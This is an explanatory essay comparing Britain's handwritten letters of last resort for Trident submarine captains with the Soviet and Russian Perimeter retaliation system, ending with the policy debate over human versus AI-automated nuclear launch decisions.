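# Britain's letters of last resort and the Soviet Dead Hand compared

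## How the British letters of last resort work

Nuclear deterrence rests on a threat to retaliate, which a country can carry out only if some of its forces survive the first attack and somebody can still order their use. Strategists call retaliation by the surviving forces a second strike. Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures and communications by which leaders make such an order, check it and carry it out. An attacker may prevent retaliation by killing the leaders, or cutting their communications, before they can order it. This is called a decapitation strike, and both Britain and the Soviet Union prepared for one. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automated back-up system for ordering retaliation, nicknamed the "Dead Hand" in the West. In Britain, each prime minister writes four identical "letters of last resort" by hand, one for the captain of each missile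 submarine, with orders to follow if a nuclear attack appears to have wiped out the government.

Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on four Vanguard-class submarines, which carry American-built Trident missiles, and it has had at least one missile submarine on patrol at all times since 1969. An enemy would struggle to find the patrolling submarine, so its missiles are well protected. Britain's leaders are harder to protect because the country is small and crowded and its government sits in one city. The United States protects its leaders with a large command network that includes converted airliners, but Britain cannot afford American defence budgets and lies much closer to Russia, as the naval history blog Naval Gazing pointed out in *Letters of Last Resort* (2026).

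Much of what the public knows about the ordinary chain of command comes from John Gower, a retired rear admiral who was the Ministry of Defence's senior policy officer for it. Gower (2019) wrote in *United Kingdom* that only the prime minister has the authority to fire, and that the armed forces' only formal role in the decision is to advise whether an option is feasible. An order would normally start in a bunker under the ministry's main building in Whitehall. Two operators handle the message together at every stage, several radio paths carry it, and two officers on the submarine, neither of them the captain, authenticate it. The submarine sends no acknowledgement because a transmission could reveal its position. For the same reason, a captain who stops hearing from home cannot radio back to ask why, and the letters exist for that situation. Gower used only information that was already public,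 so the absence of a detail from his account is weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

### From the briefing to the safe

Andy Burnham, the latest prime minister who must write the letters, took office on 20 July 2026 (Frayer, *Andy Burnham becomes U.K. prime minister*, 2026). According to *Quattro lettere su cosa fare in caso di attacco nucleare* (2026), published the same day by the Italian news site Il Post, the Chief of the Defence Staff, Richard Knighton, comes to the prime minister's office with admirals and officials and offers a set of draft letters. The prime minister can use one or start from a blank page, and a shredder is provided for the discarded drafts and notes.

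Other accounts differ on who is in the room and what they bring. Gower wrote of an "options briefing" from Cabinet Office staff. When Keir Starmer took over in July 2024, *‘Grim briefings’ on nuclear option await Starmer on first day as PM*, in the Jersey Evening Post, described the Cabinet Secretary (the country's most senior civil servant) and the defence chief explaining what a Trident missile can do, then leaving the new prime minister alone with some paper and envelopes. It mentions no drafts. Drafts would matter because they would mean that officials keep a standing set of orders to choose from, and outsiders have not established that such a set exists.

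The sealed letters go into a safe inside another safe on each submarine. David Cameron, prime minister from 2010 to 2016, has said that he asked John Major, an earlier prime minister, how he had approached writing the letters, and that he later had a helicopter lower him onto a submarine to see where his letter was kept.

The letters are used only after several living people have failed to answer. In a crisis the prime minister may nominate deputies who can make the decision if the prime minister dies. The clearest account of this arrangement is a brief that Sir Robert Armstrong, then Cabinet Secretary, prepared in June 1983 in case an election brought in a new prime minister. The National Archives hold it as CAB 196/124, and the defence blog Thin Pinstriped Line quotes it at length in *The Bomber Will Always Get Through* (2024). Under Armstrong's plan, the First Deputy would stay in Whitehall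 to cover for the prime minister. The Second Deputy would go to the fleet's headquarters at Northwood, on the edge of London, and take over if contact with the prime minister and First Deputy failed. The next backup was the "PEBBLE" groups, small parties of ministers and officials whom the government could scatter around the country before an attack. Each group, led by a senior minister, was the nucleus of a central government, and the most senior survivor could take control of the submarines.

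The same brief shows why Britain treated its submarines and its bombers differently. In 1983 the head of RAF Strike Command had authority, given in advance, to order nuclear retaliation on his own responsibility if nuclear weapons had burst in Britain and he could not get a political decision. This arrangement is called pre-delegation. Bombers survive an attack only by taking off, and their fuel then limits how long anyone can spend trying to reach a minister. The submarines of the day, which carried Polaris missiles, could wait, so Armstrong saw no need to give the fleet's commander the same power.

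### What a captain must establish first

Armstrong's brief is also the best evidence on the captain's part in the procedure, though it is 43 years old and describes the Polaris boats that Trident has since replaced. The captain was to open a sealed envelope on any sign that Britain had suffered a nuclear attack, or once the navy's broadcasts, including those meant for the Polaris boats, had been silent for four hours. The envelope held instructions from the Commander-in-Chief Fleet on when the captain could open a second envelope, which contained the prime minister's letter. Nobody has published the conditions for opening that second envelope.

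Gower confirmed that there were two envelopes in an exchange with readers beneath his essay. He wrote that both letters "were, and remain, highly classified", which suggests that the Trident boats still carry both. He described the steps between them only as a "most complex and exhaustive" process that has many stages and takes a considerable time.

The historian Peter Hennessy later wrote in his book *The Secret State* that one of the very last tests, over several days, is whether BBC Radio 4's morning news programme *Today* has gone off the air. The physicist James Acton quoted the passage in Arms Control Wonk's *MAD nukes and Englishmen* (2007), and journalists have repeated the idea ever since. Gower was more sceptical, writing that listening to the BBC was "anecdotally just one of the factors" in the admiral's instructions. He also dismissed as fiction any book that claims to reveal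 the contents of either letter. Forces News, in *The mysterious instructions to Britain's Trident-armed subs in case of nuclear apocalypse*, repeated a popular related story that submarines briefly went on nuclear alert in 2004, when a power cut silenced Radio 4 for fifteen minutes. This story looks even less reliable, because fifteen minutes of silence could not satisfy a test that runs for days, so either the story or Hennessy's description of the test needs correcting.

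Submarines could supposedly pick up Radio 4 because it went out on long wave, which carries a long way. The BBC ended that service on 27 June 2026, as it announced in WorldDAB's *Radio 4 broadcasts on Long Wave end on 27 June 2026* (2026). Burnham took office little more than three weeks later. If the navy did rely on the broadcast, it has had to find something else. Naval Gazing guessed that the replacement might be basic satellite internet.

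### Letters that nobody keeps

No captain has ever opened a letter. When the prime minister changes, officials destroy the old letters unread and replace them, but this can be delayed because nobody can swap a letter on a submarine that is out on patrol. According to Naval Gazing, Tony Blair was annoyed that one boat at sea when he took office in 1997 still carried John Major's letter. The *Guardian* reported in July 2024 that an outgoing prime minister's orders stay in force on each submarine until the replacement letter arrives. The rule may once have been different, since Armstrong wrote in his 1983 brief for an incoming prime minister that Margaret Thatcher's instructions would "cease to be operative". In *Information regarding how the handwritten sealed letters by the new Prime Minister*, a reply to a member of the public, the Ministry of Defence withheld how new letters reach a boat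 at sea.

Because the letters are destroyed, historians cannot read them later. In 2015 the ministry at first refused to confirm or deny that it held information on the letters, then decided on review that this had been "overly-cautious" and confirmed that it keeps each letter only until a newer one replaces it. On 4 July 2026 the newsletter 20 Working Days made a new freedom of information request for any documents about releasing old letters, and any showing whether the prime minister's options include the ones that newspapers list. The ministry searched and replied on 16 July that it held nothing on either point, as the newsletter reported in *Command options for PMs’ apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held* (2026). The ministry added that the Cabinet Office administers the letters and had said in 2015 that it did not hold those of earlier prime ministers.

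This does not rule out a list of options. The Cabinet Office gives the briefing, so it would be more likely to hold one, and 20 Working Days has sent it the same questions.

### Four options and one anonymous planner

The prime minister is usually said to have four options: order the captain to retaliate, order the captain not to, tell the captain to join an ally such as the United States or Australia, or leave the decision to the captain. This list has a short history and is not official doctrine, though news reports repeat it so regularly that it can seem to be.

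An early version of the list of options, quoted by Acton from Hennessy, came from a single unnamed "veteran nuclear planner". The planner's four options were to come under American command, to make for Australia, to "take out Moscow" (or whichever capital had launched the attack), and to use one's own judgement. They did not include an order not to retaliate. The *Guardian* printed much the same list in 2016, saying that the options "are said to include" these. The version now in circulation combines the United States and Australia into one option and adds "do not retaliate". The London Economic attributes this version to Hennessy too, but in his lecture *What are prime ministers for?* he named only two choices, to retaliate or not to retaliate. Il Post lists Canada as a possible ally where others have Australia. Forces News, a military news service, introduces its list with "as far as we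 know".

The public evidence for these options comes only from a historian's well-placed, anonymous contacts. Nothing suggests that anyone invented the options. A sensible person would come up with the same ones, and a planner who had seen the briefing may well have described it accurately. But the evidence gives no reason to think that these are the only options. The prime minister writes the letter by hand and can write anything, including an order with conditions attached.

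James Callaghan, prime minister from 1976 to 1979, came closest to disclosing his choice. He told an interviewer that if he had felt it necessary to use the weapon, "then I would have done it". He was speaking about using the deterrent in general and did not reveal what his letters said.

The options also differ in how much they leave to the captain. A prime minister who orders retaliation has made the decision in advance, and the captain has to establish that the conditions for it hold. The instruction "use your own judgement" delegates the decision itself to the captain, who will know less about the war than almost any minister would have.

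### Firing without a code from shore

The letters would be useless if the crew needed a code from London to launch, because they cover the case in which the people who hold that code are dead or unreachable. The United States makes wide use of permissive action links, which block a nuclear weapon until someone enters a code that only higher headquarters hold. Gower wrote that the British system has no such links, physical or electronic, because of the last-resort policy, and that each submarine evidently sails with everything it needs to fire at a wide range of potential enemies.

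The crew is therefore the barrier to an unauthorised launch. Several officers have to act together, and the captain has to turn a key. An anonymous source with knowledge of the launch procedures told the journalist Duncan Campbell, for Byline Times' *Key UK Nuclear Deterrent Link Destroyed Over Yorkshire* (2026), that only the weapons officer and their deputy may open the safe that holds the decoding equipment and firing keys. According to the source, marines with baseball bats stand by to stop anyone else who tries, including the captain.

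Officials usually describe the force's missiles as being at "several days' notice to fire". Since 1994 the patrolling submarine has carried them without targets loaded, and the crew does not normally stand ready to launch at once. Gower called this "a measure of political signalling of restraint" and said that no physical restriction prevents a faster launch. The prime minister can shorten the notice in a crisis, and every boat spends part of its patrol practising at very high readiness. Robert Forsyth, a retired submarine commander and now a critic of Trident, objected in the same exchange that a force at such long notice is badly placed to answer a surprise attack. Gower replied that such an attack is extremely unlikely and is far from the only thing the patrols deter. The delay matters little for the letters, because a hidden submarine does not have to fire before enemy missiles land and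 the captain's checks may take days anyway.

### How old the letters are

Gower and Forsyth also disagree about when the practice began. According to Gower, last-resort arrangements have been part of the deterrent since Britain first adopted submarine missiles in the late 1960s, although the government acknowledged them only in 2008. Forsyth, who was second-in-command of a Polaris submarine and left the navy in 1981, wrote that his crew had no need for a letter, "which came in in later years", because he and his captain knew that their missiles were for Moscow and that they would fire them only in retaliation. The Jersey Evening Post and Naval Gazing both date the letters to the early 1970s, but neither cites a document.

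Armstrong's 1983 brief describes Thatcher's instructions as already in force, so the practice began no later than that year, but the brief doesn't show exactly when. Forsyth's memory may still be partly right, because Gower's later comments refer to the last resort "when introduced", which seems to suggest that it began some time after the first patrols. The two men may also be partly describing different things, since even before prime ministers began writing letters, the navy could have had rules for a captain who lost contact.

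The idea is older than the letters. In the 1960s ministers empowered the head of Bomber Command to retaliate "in the last resort". In 1962 an officer on the defence chief's staff admitted that he was "not sure" how anyone proposed to control the navy's future deterrent. Armstrong argued for the letters on the grounds that Britain's deterrent would not be credible in all circumstances if the country made no provision for total destruction and the Russians found out.

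### The loss of the emergency balloon

Until recently, Britain had one more fallback between an ordinary firing order and the letters. SUNFLOWER, which entered service in 2003, was a tethered balloon that lifted a radio antenna 1,500 metres long. If war threatened, a convoy of trucks would carry it from a warehouse in Dundee to a hiding place far from likely targets. After an attack, a surviving successor to the prime minister could use it to send orders to a submerged submarine.

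On 4 September 2026 the balloon broke up during its annual test at Topcliffe in Yorkshire, in view of a main road. Strong gusts hit parts of the region that day. Videos show the balloon partly deflated and spinning before the tether, which was also the antenna, snapped. The Ministry of Defence would not tell Byline Times whether it suspected weather or sabotage.

Campbell described SUNFLOWER as Britain's only emergency link for retaliation orders. Gower had written in 2019 that the system has multiple paths and no single point of failure, and that at least one path would survive even a devastating nuclear attack. The claim about multiple paths still holds. Two fixed stations carry the routine traffic on very-low-frequency signals, which reach submarines under water, and Campbell's anonymous source said the navy would need the balloon only if everything else had failed. The claim about survival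 is now harder to believe, because fixed stations are obvious targets and the balloon was the only publicly known mobile British link built for use after an attack. Gower declined to describe the fall-back arrangements, so others may exist.

The balloon arrangement had weaknesses even before the accident. For more than eight years, Staff Sergeant George Cowan had been the only person qualified to fly the balloon, according to the citation for a medal the Royal Signals Institute gave him in 2014. France, by contrast, has at least two balloons for the same purpose, with crews in widely separate places.

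The letters do not depend on SUNFLOWER, but losing it could lead a captain to open them sooner. Under the 1983 rule a captain had to measure radio silence, which can have more than one cause. If an attack destroyed both fixed stations while a deputy prime minister survived in a bunker with no way to transmit, the naval broadcasts would stop just as they would if nobody were left. Unless a later check caught the difference, the captain would then open the orders of a prime minister whose lawful successor was still alive.

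## How the Soviet Perimeter system works, and how automatic it is

Soviet planners built their nuclear forces to absorb an attack and then retaliate. In the second half of the 1960s, rival missile design bureaus clashed over strategy in what was known as the "small civil war". A government commission settled the dispute by recommending a "deep second strike", in which missiles in hardened silos would survive the first attack and fire afterwards. The arms-control researcher Pavel Podvig traced the Soviet command system back to this choice in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025). Under the assumptions in one Soviet document, only about 15 per cent of mobile missile launchers would survive, but those could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. The plan depended on getting a launch order to the surviving missiles.

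The alternative was launch on warning, which means firing when sensors report incoming missiles, before any has landed. According to Podvig, the Soviet Union considered this and rejected it, partly because radars on its own territory would detect the missiles too late. But Varfolomei Korobushin, a retired general who had been responsible for the control systems of the Strategic Rocket Forces (the service that runs the land-based missiles), said in 1992 that the main objective had been to launch as soon as sensors detected an attack. He said an order took 13 seconds to travel from Moscow to every launch site. His interview appears in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon based on interviews with former Soviet officials.

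Both strategies had the same weak point, the leadership in Moscow. The danger seemed to grow in December 1983, when the United States began installing Pershing II missiles in West Germany. Soviet planners expected only 10 to 15 minutes between the first radar contact and impact, according to journalist Nicholas Thompson's *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009). But Korobushin said that his service had developed a system for ordering missile launches in 1977, after the Americans built flying command posts, so the Pershings cannot have been the original reason for the work.

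### From the preliminary command to the launch

In peacetime, Soviet launch equipment physically cannot carry out a launch order until the leaders enable it with what Podvig calls a preliminary command. When the early-warning system raises an alarm, the duty officer at the General Staff, the top military headquarters, sets up a conference call that probably includes the head of state, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agree, they send the preliminary command from their "nuclear suitcases". The command doesn't launch anything, so they might send it on fairly weak evidence. They would then wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before deciding whether to retaliate.

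The preliminary command also authorises at least one reserve command post to order a launch if the leaders die. Thompson, whose main source was a retired colonel who had helped to build Perimeter, described what happens next as a series of tests. Seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors check for signs of a nuclear explosion. If they detect one, the system checks whether any link to the General Staff still works. If a link works, and somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour passes without further signs of attack, the system shuts down, on the assumption that someone is alive to give orders. If no link works, authority to launch passes to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker, who could be a minister sent there during the crisis or a 25-year-old junior officer.

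Accounts differ on when the leaders would start this process. Thompson wrote that a high official would switch Perimeter on in a crisis. Podvig thinks the leaders would normally give the preliminary command only after the early-warning system had detected an attack.

Once the bunker issues the order, command rockets broadcast it as they fly over the country, using radio transmitters carried in place of warheads. Korobushin said that their silos could withstand more than twice the pressure that ordinary missile silos were built for. Missiles that have survived in their silos pick up the signal and launch without any action by their crews. Blair, the American researcher who reconstructed the 1984 test, wrote that truck-mounted missiles would also fire automatically. Podvig describes automatic firing only for missiles in silos, and says that later versions also send the order to mobile missile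 regiments, submarines and bombers.

Podvig (2026) explains in *Is the Dead Hand back?* that he uses the name Perimeter only for the rockets and radios. He considers the rules that let a reserve post act alone to be part of the wider command system. Most other writers call the whole arrangement Perimeter. Some of the disagreement about whether "Perimeter" is automatic comes from this difference in usage.

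### The test of 13 November 1984

On that day American intelligence tracked two Soviet long-range missiles that took off 40 minutes apart, in what looked like a routine test. In *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, Bruce Blair (1993) argued that it was an exercise of the whole retaliation system. Blair, a former American missile launch officer, based his account on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system, and American officials confirmed key details. He did not name any of them.

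In Blair's reconstruction, the General Staff first activated the system. It sent a "fail deadly" message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to a special radio station in the Moscow military district. The message contained part of the unlock codes that the General Staff normally kept to itself to prevent unauthorised launches. This allowed the station to order a launch on its own. The station sent the order to a command rocket, an SS-20, at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket flew within radio range of SS-18s, large intercontinental missiles in silos in Kazakhstan, and relayed the order from space. One SS-18 left its silo and flew to a test area on the Kamchatka peninsula, in the Soviet Far East.

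Blair gave command rockets a flight time of 30 minutes, but the two launches were 40 minutes apart. Either the SS-18 launched some time after receiving its order, or one of the figures is approximate.

The test is good evidence that a rocket could relay an order from a radio station to a missile in its silo, but much weaker evidence about how the order would originate. Blair did not report that anyone simulated nuclear explosions or cut the station's links during the exercise, and either a person or a circuit at the station could have sent the order.

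### Who makes the last decision

Blair wrote that only a small team had to be present, to carry out "certain mechanical procedures", and that the rest was "totally automated". Electronic devices would detect nearby nuclear explosions and the loss of contact with the General Staff, then compose and transmit the launch order. Korobushin went further, telling John Hines, who led the Pentagon study, that a combination of light, radioactivity and overpressure would set off the command rockets, and that "there was no need for anyone to push a button". He added that the system was off and would be activated only in a crisis.

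Valery Yarynich, the colonel who was Thompson's main source, insisted that people made the decision. He said Soviet designers had produced several systems before 1985 that could retaliate without human involvement, but the high command had rejected them all. In the system it adopted, he said, once explosions have occurred and all communications have failed, "the people in this facility can—I would like to underline can—launch". In his book *The Dead Hand*, the journalist David Hoffman also describes duty officers who make the final decision. According to the Wilson Center's *Book Discussion*, Hoffman relied largely on the papers of Vitaly Katayev, a Central Committee official who kept detailed technical notebooks.

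Andrian Danilevich, another of Hines's interviewees, supports Yarynich on the rejected designs. Danilevich, who advised the chief of the General Staff on doctrine, said that the Soviets had explored automatic triggers, judged them "too dangerous and unreliable" and stopped developing them. But several other interviewees said that the automatic trigger had been deployed, for use only in crises, as the historians Burr and Savranskaya (2009) pointed out when they published the study in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*.

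These witnesses were not equally well placed to know. Korobushin and Yarynich were closest to the equipment. According to West Hawaii Today (2012), Yarynich spent ten days in November 1983 in a tunnel in the Urals, working out whether a radio signal could get out of a mountain where crews were building a command post. Danilevich worked on doctrine and may have known less about what engineers had installed. But the record of Korobushin's interview is a summary from notes of a conversation that lasted about an hour. It took place in Katayev's office and Katayev joined in, although Hines and his colleagues usually tried to question people separately so that they would not influence each other. Hoffman relied on Katayev's papers, so his book and Korobushin's interview are not entirely independent.

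The best evidence from the time is a Central Committee document of 1985, the year Thompson says Perimeter came into service. In it, Oleg Belyakov, who ran the committee's department for military industry, complained that a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system" had not received enough attention. Under the proposal, leaders would activate the system in a crisis and tell the adversary they had done so. Belyakov would hardly have written this if such a system had already been in operation. Podvig published the document in *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006), on his blog Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, and concluded that the Soviet Union never built an automatic Dead Hand. In 2025 he wrote that the command system had never operated in automatic mode. A document from 1985 cannot show what happened later, though, and Korobushin was talking about the system as it stood in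 1992.

Podvig's view has shifted slightly. In 2006 he told a reader that Perimeter "did not and does not" have an automatic response, but in 2026 he wrote that it could already work automatically in the 1980s. He was responding to Victor Khalin, a retired major-general who helped upgrade the Urals command post after 2005. Khalin wrote that the upgraded system can work "both in automated and in automatic mode". In the automated mode, machines prepare the launch order and a person completes it. In the automatic mode, they need no person. The simplest explanation that fits most of the testimony is that engineers built an automatic mode and commanders never used it, though nobody has published a document that confirms this.

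Blair and Yarynich may also have been describing the same crew in different words. A crew that follows mechanical procedures can still refuse to act, provided that the launch really depends on the crew. Podvig doubts that this safeguard matters much at a reserve post. He asked whether it makes a difference if an operator deep inside a mountain turns a key when a red light comes on, or if the signal goes straight to the circuit. He worries more about automation earlier, when officers assess the early-warning data and leaders issue the preliminary command.

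Whether a person has to act still matters, because that person might not. Yarynich could not say whether he would have fired, and Podvig acknowledged in 2025 that it is unknown how much freedom the bunker crew would have. There is much less doubt about the next stage, because once the command rockets fly, the crews of the silo-based missiles have no chance to refuse.

### Its condition in 2026

Perimeter almost certainly still exists. Viktor Yesin, a former senior commander in the Strategic Rocket Forces, told the Russian newspaper *Zvezda* that it "is functioning, it has even been improved", according to Warrior Maven's *This might be Russia's scariest doomsday weapon*. He was discussing what Russia might do if the United States put intermediate-range missiles in Europe.

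Much more detail came out in September 2026 from more than two million Russian military procurement documents, which the Danish investigative outlet Danwatch had examined with the *Sunday Times* and the Dossier Center, a Russian investigative group. Many concerned Object 1335, a bunker inside Kosvinsky Kamen, the mountain in the Urals where Yarynich had run his radio tests. Between 2018 and 2024, the Russian military bought more than 600 kilometres of electric cable for the site and enough steel for three Eiffel Towers, according to Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026).

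The purchases are well documented, but the word "reactivated" is probably wrong. Podvig replied that Russia could not reactivate something it had never switched off. He pointed to a poster the Dossier Center had found on the history of the military unit that runs the bunker. According to the poster, construction began in 1982 and continues today under presidential decrees. Podvig concluded that the upgrade had probably expanded what the bunker can do, but he saw no sign that its function had changed. He also noted that Object 1335 is one of many reserve command posts, some of them airborne.

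Russian media gave conflicting accounts. On 27 September, Marina Yesina (2026) reported in the government newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta* that the army had modernised Perimeter, but she attributed the finding to the British and Danish journalists (*Россия модернизировала систему ответного ядерного удара "Периметр"*). Two days later, Olivera Ikodinović (2026) wrote in Sputnik Serbia, a Russian state outlet, that the reports of a renewed bunker and a reactivated Perimeter were untrue (*Тајни бункер, „мртва рука“ и ново руско нуклеарно оружје*). Neither article is an official statement about how the system works. Khalin's description of the two modes is the most specific recent Russian testimony.

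Some people also claim that Perimeter now uses artificial intelligence, but they cite no document or named official. Podvig's 2026 account, the most detailed recent one in English, does not describe any AI in the system. Khalin's word "automatic" is not evidence of AI either, because a circuit that tests a few fixed conditions is automatic, and Soviet engineers could build one in the 1980s. Nobody has shown that any part of Russian early warning or command uses AI, though secrecy makes it impossible to rule out.

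Russia's declared policy has changed more visibly than Perimeter has. In 2020 Russia reserved the right to use nuclear weapons if it received reliable data that ballistic missiles were on their way, and in 2024 it extended this to a mass launch of other air and space weapons. That would allow launch on warning, which would make Perimeter less important. Podvig suspects that the wording may be meant to keep potential attackers uncertain, because the Soviet Union's reasons for preferring to wait still apply.

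### The two systems side by side

The British government admits that the letters exist but hides what they say, whereas the Soviet Union hid the whole Perimeter system, even from its own arms negotiators. Yuli Kvitsinsky, the lead negotiator when engineers were building Perimeter, told Thompson that nobody had informed him of it, and George Shultz, the American secretary of state for most of the Reagan years, had never heard of it. Thompson attributed the secrecy partly to Soviet fears that the United States would find a way to disable the system, but mainly to Perimeter's purpose, which Yarynich and a former Soviet space official said was to restrain Soviet leaders.

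| | Letters of last resort | Perimeter |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The prime minister, or the captain if the letter leaves it to them | Leaders enable the system; a bunker crew then decides, unless it is in automatic mode |
| When | On taking office, possibly years before an attack | Leaders act in a crisis or on warning of attack; the crew acts after explosions |
| On what information | The prime minister has a briefing; the captain has radio silence and other checks | Sensor reports of nuclear explosions and dead links to the General Staff |
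| Who can still refuse | The captain and the other officers needed for a launch | The leaders, by not enabling it, and probably the bunker crew |
| What was kept secret | The orders, and most of the captain's checks | The system's existence in Soviet times; its settings and the crew's instructions still |

### If communications fail but nobody has attacked

Suppose that a technical fault cuts the leaders off from their nuclear forces, and that there has been no attack.

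If the British navy's broadcasts stopped and the 1983 rule still applies, the captain of the patrolling submarine would open the fleet commander's envelope after four hours of silence and begin the checks, which may take days. If Britain had not been attacked, the captain should find plenty of signs of life in that time, such as civilian radio. It is unknown whether the instructions require evidence of a nuclear explosion or only a long enough silence, and whether a captain who is still in doubt may break radio silence to ask. If all the checks wrongly indicated an attack, the captain would open the prime minister's letter, whose contents are also unknown. Carrying out an order to retaliate would still take several officers.

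In Russia, the result of the fault depends on whether the leaders had already sent a preliminary command. In ordinary peacetime they have not, so the equipment cannot transmit a launch order and nothing happens. If they sent the command in a crisis before the fault, the reserve post's loss of contact with the General Staff meets one condition for a launch. The other condition is not met, because the sensors have found no explosions. On paper, this is a stronger barrier than any Britain is known to have, because loss of contact alone can never be enough for a launch.

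A mistaken launch would therefore need a second error at the same time, a false report of a nuclear explosion. Analysts at RAND, an American research organisation, treated the Dead Hand falsely indicating an attack as one of three main routes to an inadvertent nuclear war. When Hines asked whether an earthquake could trigger the system, General Korobushin replied that it was off except in a crisis, but did not say whether its sensors could distinguish an earthquake from a bomb. It is unknown how many sensors must give matching signals, or how strong those signals must be.

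The fault would also make the system harder to stop. In Thompson's account, Perimeter shuts down if it has a working link to the General Staff, and here the link is dead. It is unknown whether the preliminary command expires or whether the leaders can cancel it some other way. In automatic mode, the command rockets would now launch. Otherwise the bunker crew would decide, and it is unknown whether they would have any information beyond the faulty sensors and the dead link.

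## The case for human decision and the case for automation

The British and Soviet systems both usually leave the final step to people, either a submarine captain with a letter or a crew in a bunker. Most writers on AI and nuclear weapons hold that a human must make the decision whether to launch, and several governments have promised that one will. A few argue that automation could make deterrence safer, as the designers of Perimeter did for a different reason. The history also suggests that human and automatic retaliation are less distinct than people make them out to be.

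### Why a person should decide

Shanahan (2025), a retired American lieutenant general who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that people have common sense, causal reasoning and moral judgement that machines cannot replicate. He worries less about a machine with authority to launch, which he thinks governments can ban fairly easily, than about errors earlier in the process. Errors from a flawed model in one system can spread to others. Officials under pressure may then believe the result because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The leader may not know that AI shaped the intelligence.

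Lin (2025), a Stanford researcher, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that the decision also calls for wisdom, compassion and mercy. He leaves open whether computers could ever show these qualities, and he thinks people who have no real fear of nuclear war are probably the wrong people to decide. As an example of machine error, he cites a training tape that somebody loaded into an American warning computer in 1979. A realistic tape supplies the same data as a real attack, so an AI that received only the sensor data would almost certainly have classified it as an attack.

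In *Whither Skynet?* (2019), the weapons analyst Luke O'Brien added an argument from accountability, citing a rule in a 1970s IBM training document that a computer must never make a management decision because nobody can hold it accountable. This argument is weaker for a last-resort system than for most others. By the time a captain opens the letter, the prime minister who wrote it is probably dead, as are many of the voters and judges who could have held anyone accountable. Accountability may still make a prime minister write the letter more carefully.

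People also make mistakes. Lowther (2019), then a professor at an American army school, complained in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* that sceptics expect perfection from AI but not from people. Stress, groupthink and bias distort human decisions. He argued that layers of security have prevented nuclear mistakes and that an AI would need the same layers.

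Having a person in charge doesn't guarantee much judgement, either. Lee Butler, who commanded America's strategic forces at the end of the Cold War, said the planners' arrangements in practice pushed the president "invariably toward a decision to launch under attack" (quoted in Blair, *MAD Fiction*, 2014).

The part of Shanahan's case that depends on machines reasoning badly gets weaker as they improve, and he expects them to match or exceed people in more and more national security work. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, made a case that depends less on how well machines reason. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* (2026), the host said that he would already choose a self-driving taxi over an ordinary human driver, and asked why intelligence and targeting should be different. Vaddi agreed that AI agents would probably do much of that work better. But he said that using nuclear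 weapons is a political decision, in which a president must weigh questions such as whether the other country's people would fight on. He argued that if cold analysis were enough, America could have fed its war plan into a computer long ago.

### What governments have promised

In a joint paper submitted to a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 2022, the United States, Britain and France promised human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan pointed out that the paper does not mention AI. In its defence AI strategy that June, Britain had promised to maintain "human political control" of its weapons at all times, whatever use it made of AI.

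The American Nuclear Posture Review, published in October 2022, promised to keep a human "in the loop" in all cases. Chris McGuire, who had suggested such a commitment while working at the White House in 2021, told ChinaTalk that Pentagon officials found the idea weird. He thinks the commitment got into the review almost because the officials had bigger things to worry about.

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The affirmation was not binding, and Vaddi, who worked on arms control in the Biden administration, would not call it an agreement, but he counted it a success that both governments' accounts of the meeting included the same sentence. Congress then added a statement of policy to the defence act for 2025. According to *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), it says that AI should not compromise the principle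 of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's order. Vaddi said in 2026 that the Pentagon had recently confirmed that its position was unchanged.

Russia joined none of these statements. The statements also leave room for a good deal of AI. McGuire said people often misquote the commitment as a ban on AI throughout nuclear command and control. He thinks AI will greatly help early warning, but he wants to reserve the first decision to use nuclear weapons for the president. Once the missiles are flying, he said, "all bets are off", and AI might even make some later decisions. The American text is stricter, since it covers "all cases". But the letters and Perimeter both exist for the period after an attack, when McGuire's version of the rule is loosest.

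### An American Dead Hand

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), two American specialists who taught nuclear command and control, argued in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* that presidents have less and less time to decide how to respond to an attack. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to arrive, whereas land-based missiles take about 30 minutes and submarine missiles about 15. They feared that hypersonic and stealthy cruise missiles could leave a president with six minutes at most.

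The United States would currently detect an attack, decide on a response and then direct its forces to carry it out. Lowther and McGiffin suggested that the president might have to decide first, by approving responses to various kinds of attack in advance. An AI system would then detect the attack, choose the approved response that fitted and send the orders. They said this would go well beyond Perimeter, because the system would rely on its own assessment of the incoming threat. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, pointed out that such a system would not necessarily wait for a nuclear explosion.

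The article is more tentative than its title, which Lowther later admitted was meant to provoke. AI was one of four options. The others were to build forces better able to survive a first strike, to strike first when intelligence showed an attack was coming, and to put adversaries under the same time pressure until they agreed to negotiate. Lowther and McGiffin acknowledged that AI often fails, and that a system cannot learn nuclear war through repeated play, as it can the board game Go. They returned to the idea in March 2024 with *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published by War on the Rocks.

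O'Brien thought they had misread the threat. Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is harder to track than an ordinary intercontinental missile, but it is slower over a long distance, so it gives leaders more warning. Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, cannot reach a headquarters in Nebraska. For decades, submarines have been able to fire cruise missiles at Washington. He also doubted that an automated system could cope with wartime data, because an enemy would feed it false information and destroy the sensors, whereas the pieces on a Go board are always visible.

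O'Brien is persuasive about the new weapons, but he accepted that Washington remains vulnerable to cruise missiles. The political scientist Michael Horowitz told Field that losing a few minutes matters less as long as enough forces survive to retaliate. Lowther and McGiffin objected that this means absorbing a first strike that would kill many Americans and perhaps the country's leaders. Firing sooner would not stop the missiles already on their way, though it might destroy some that the enemy held back.

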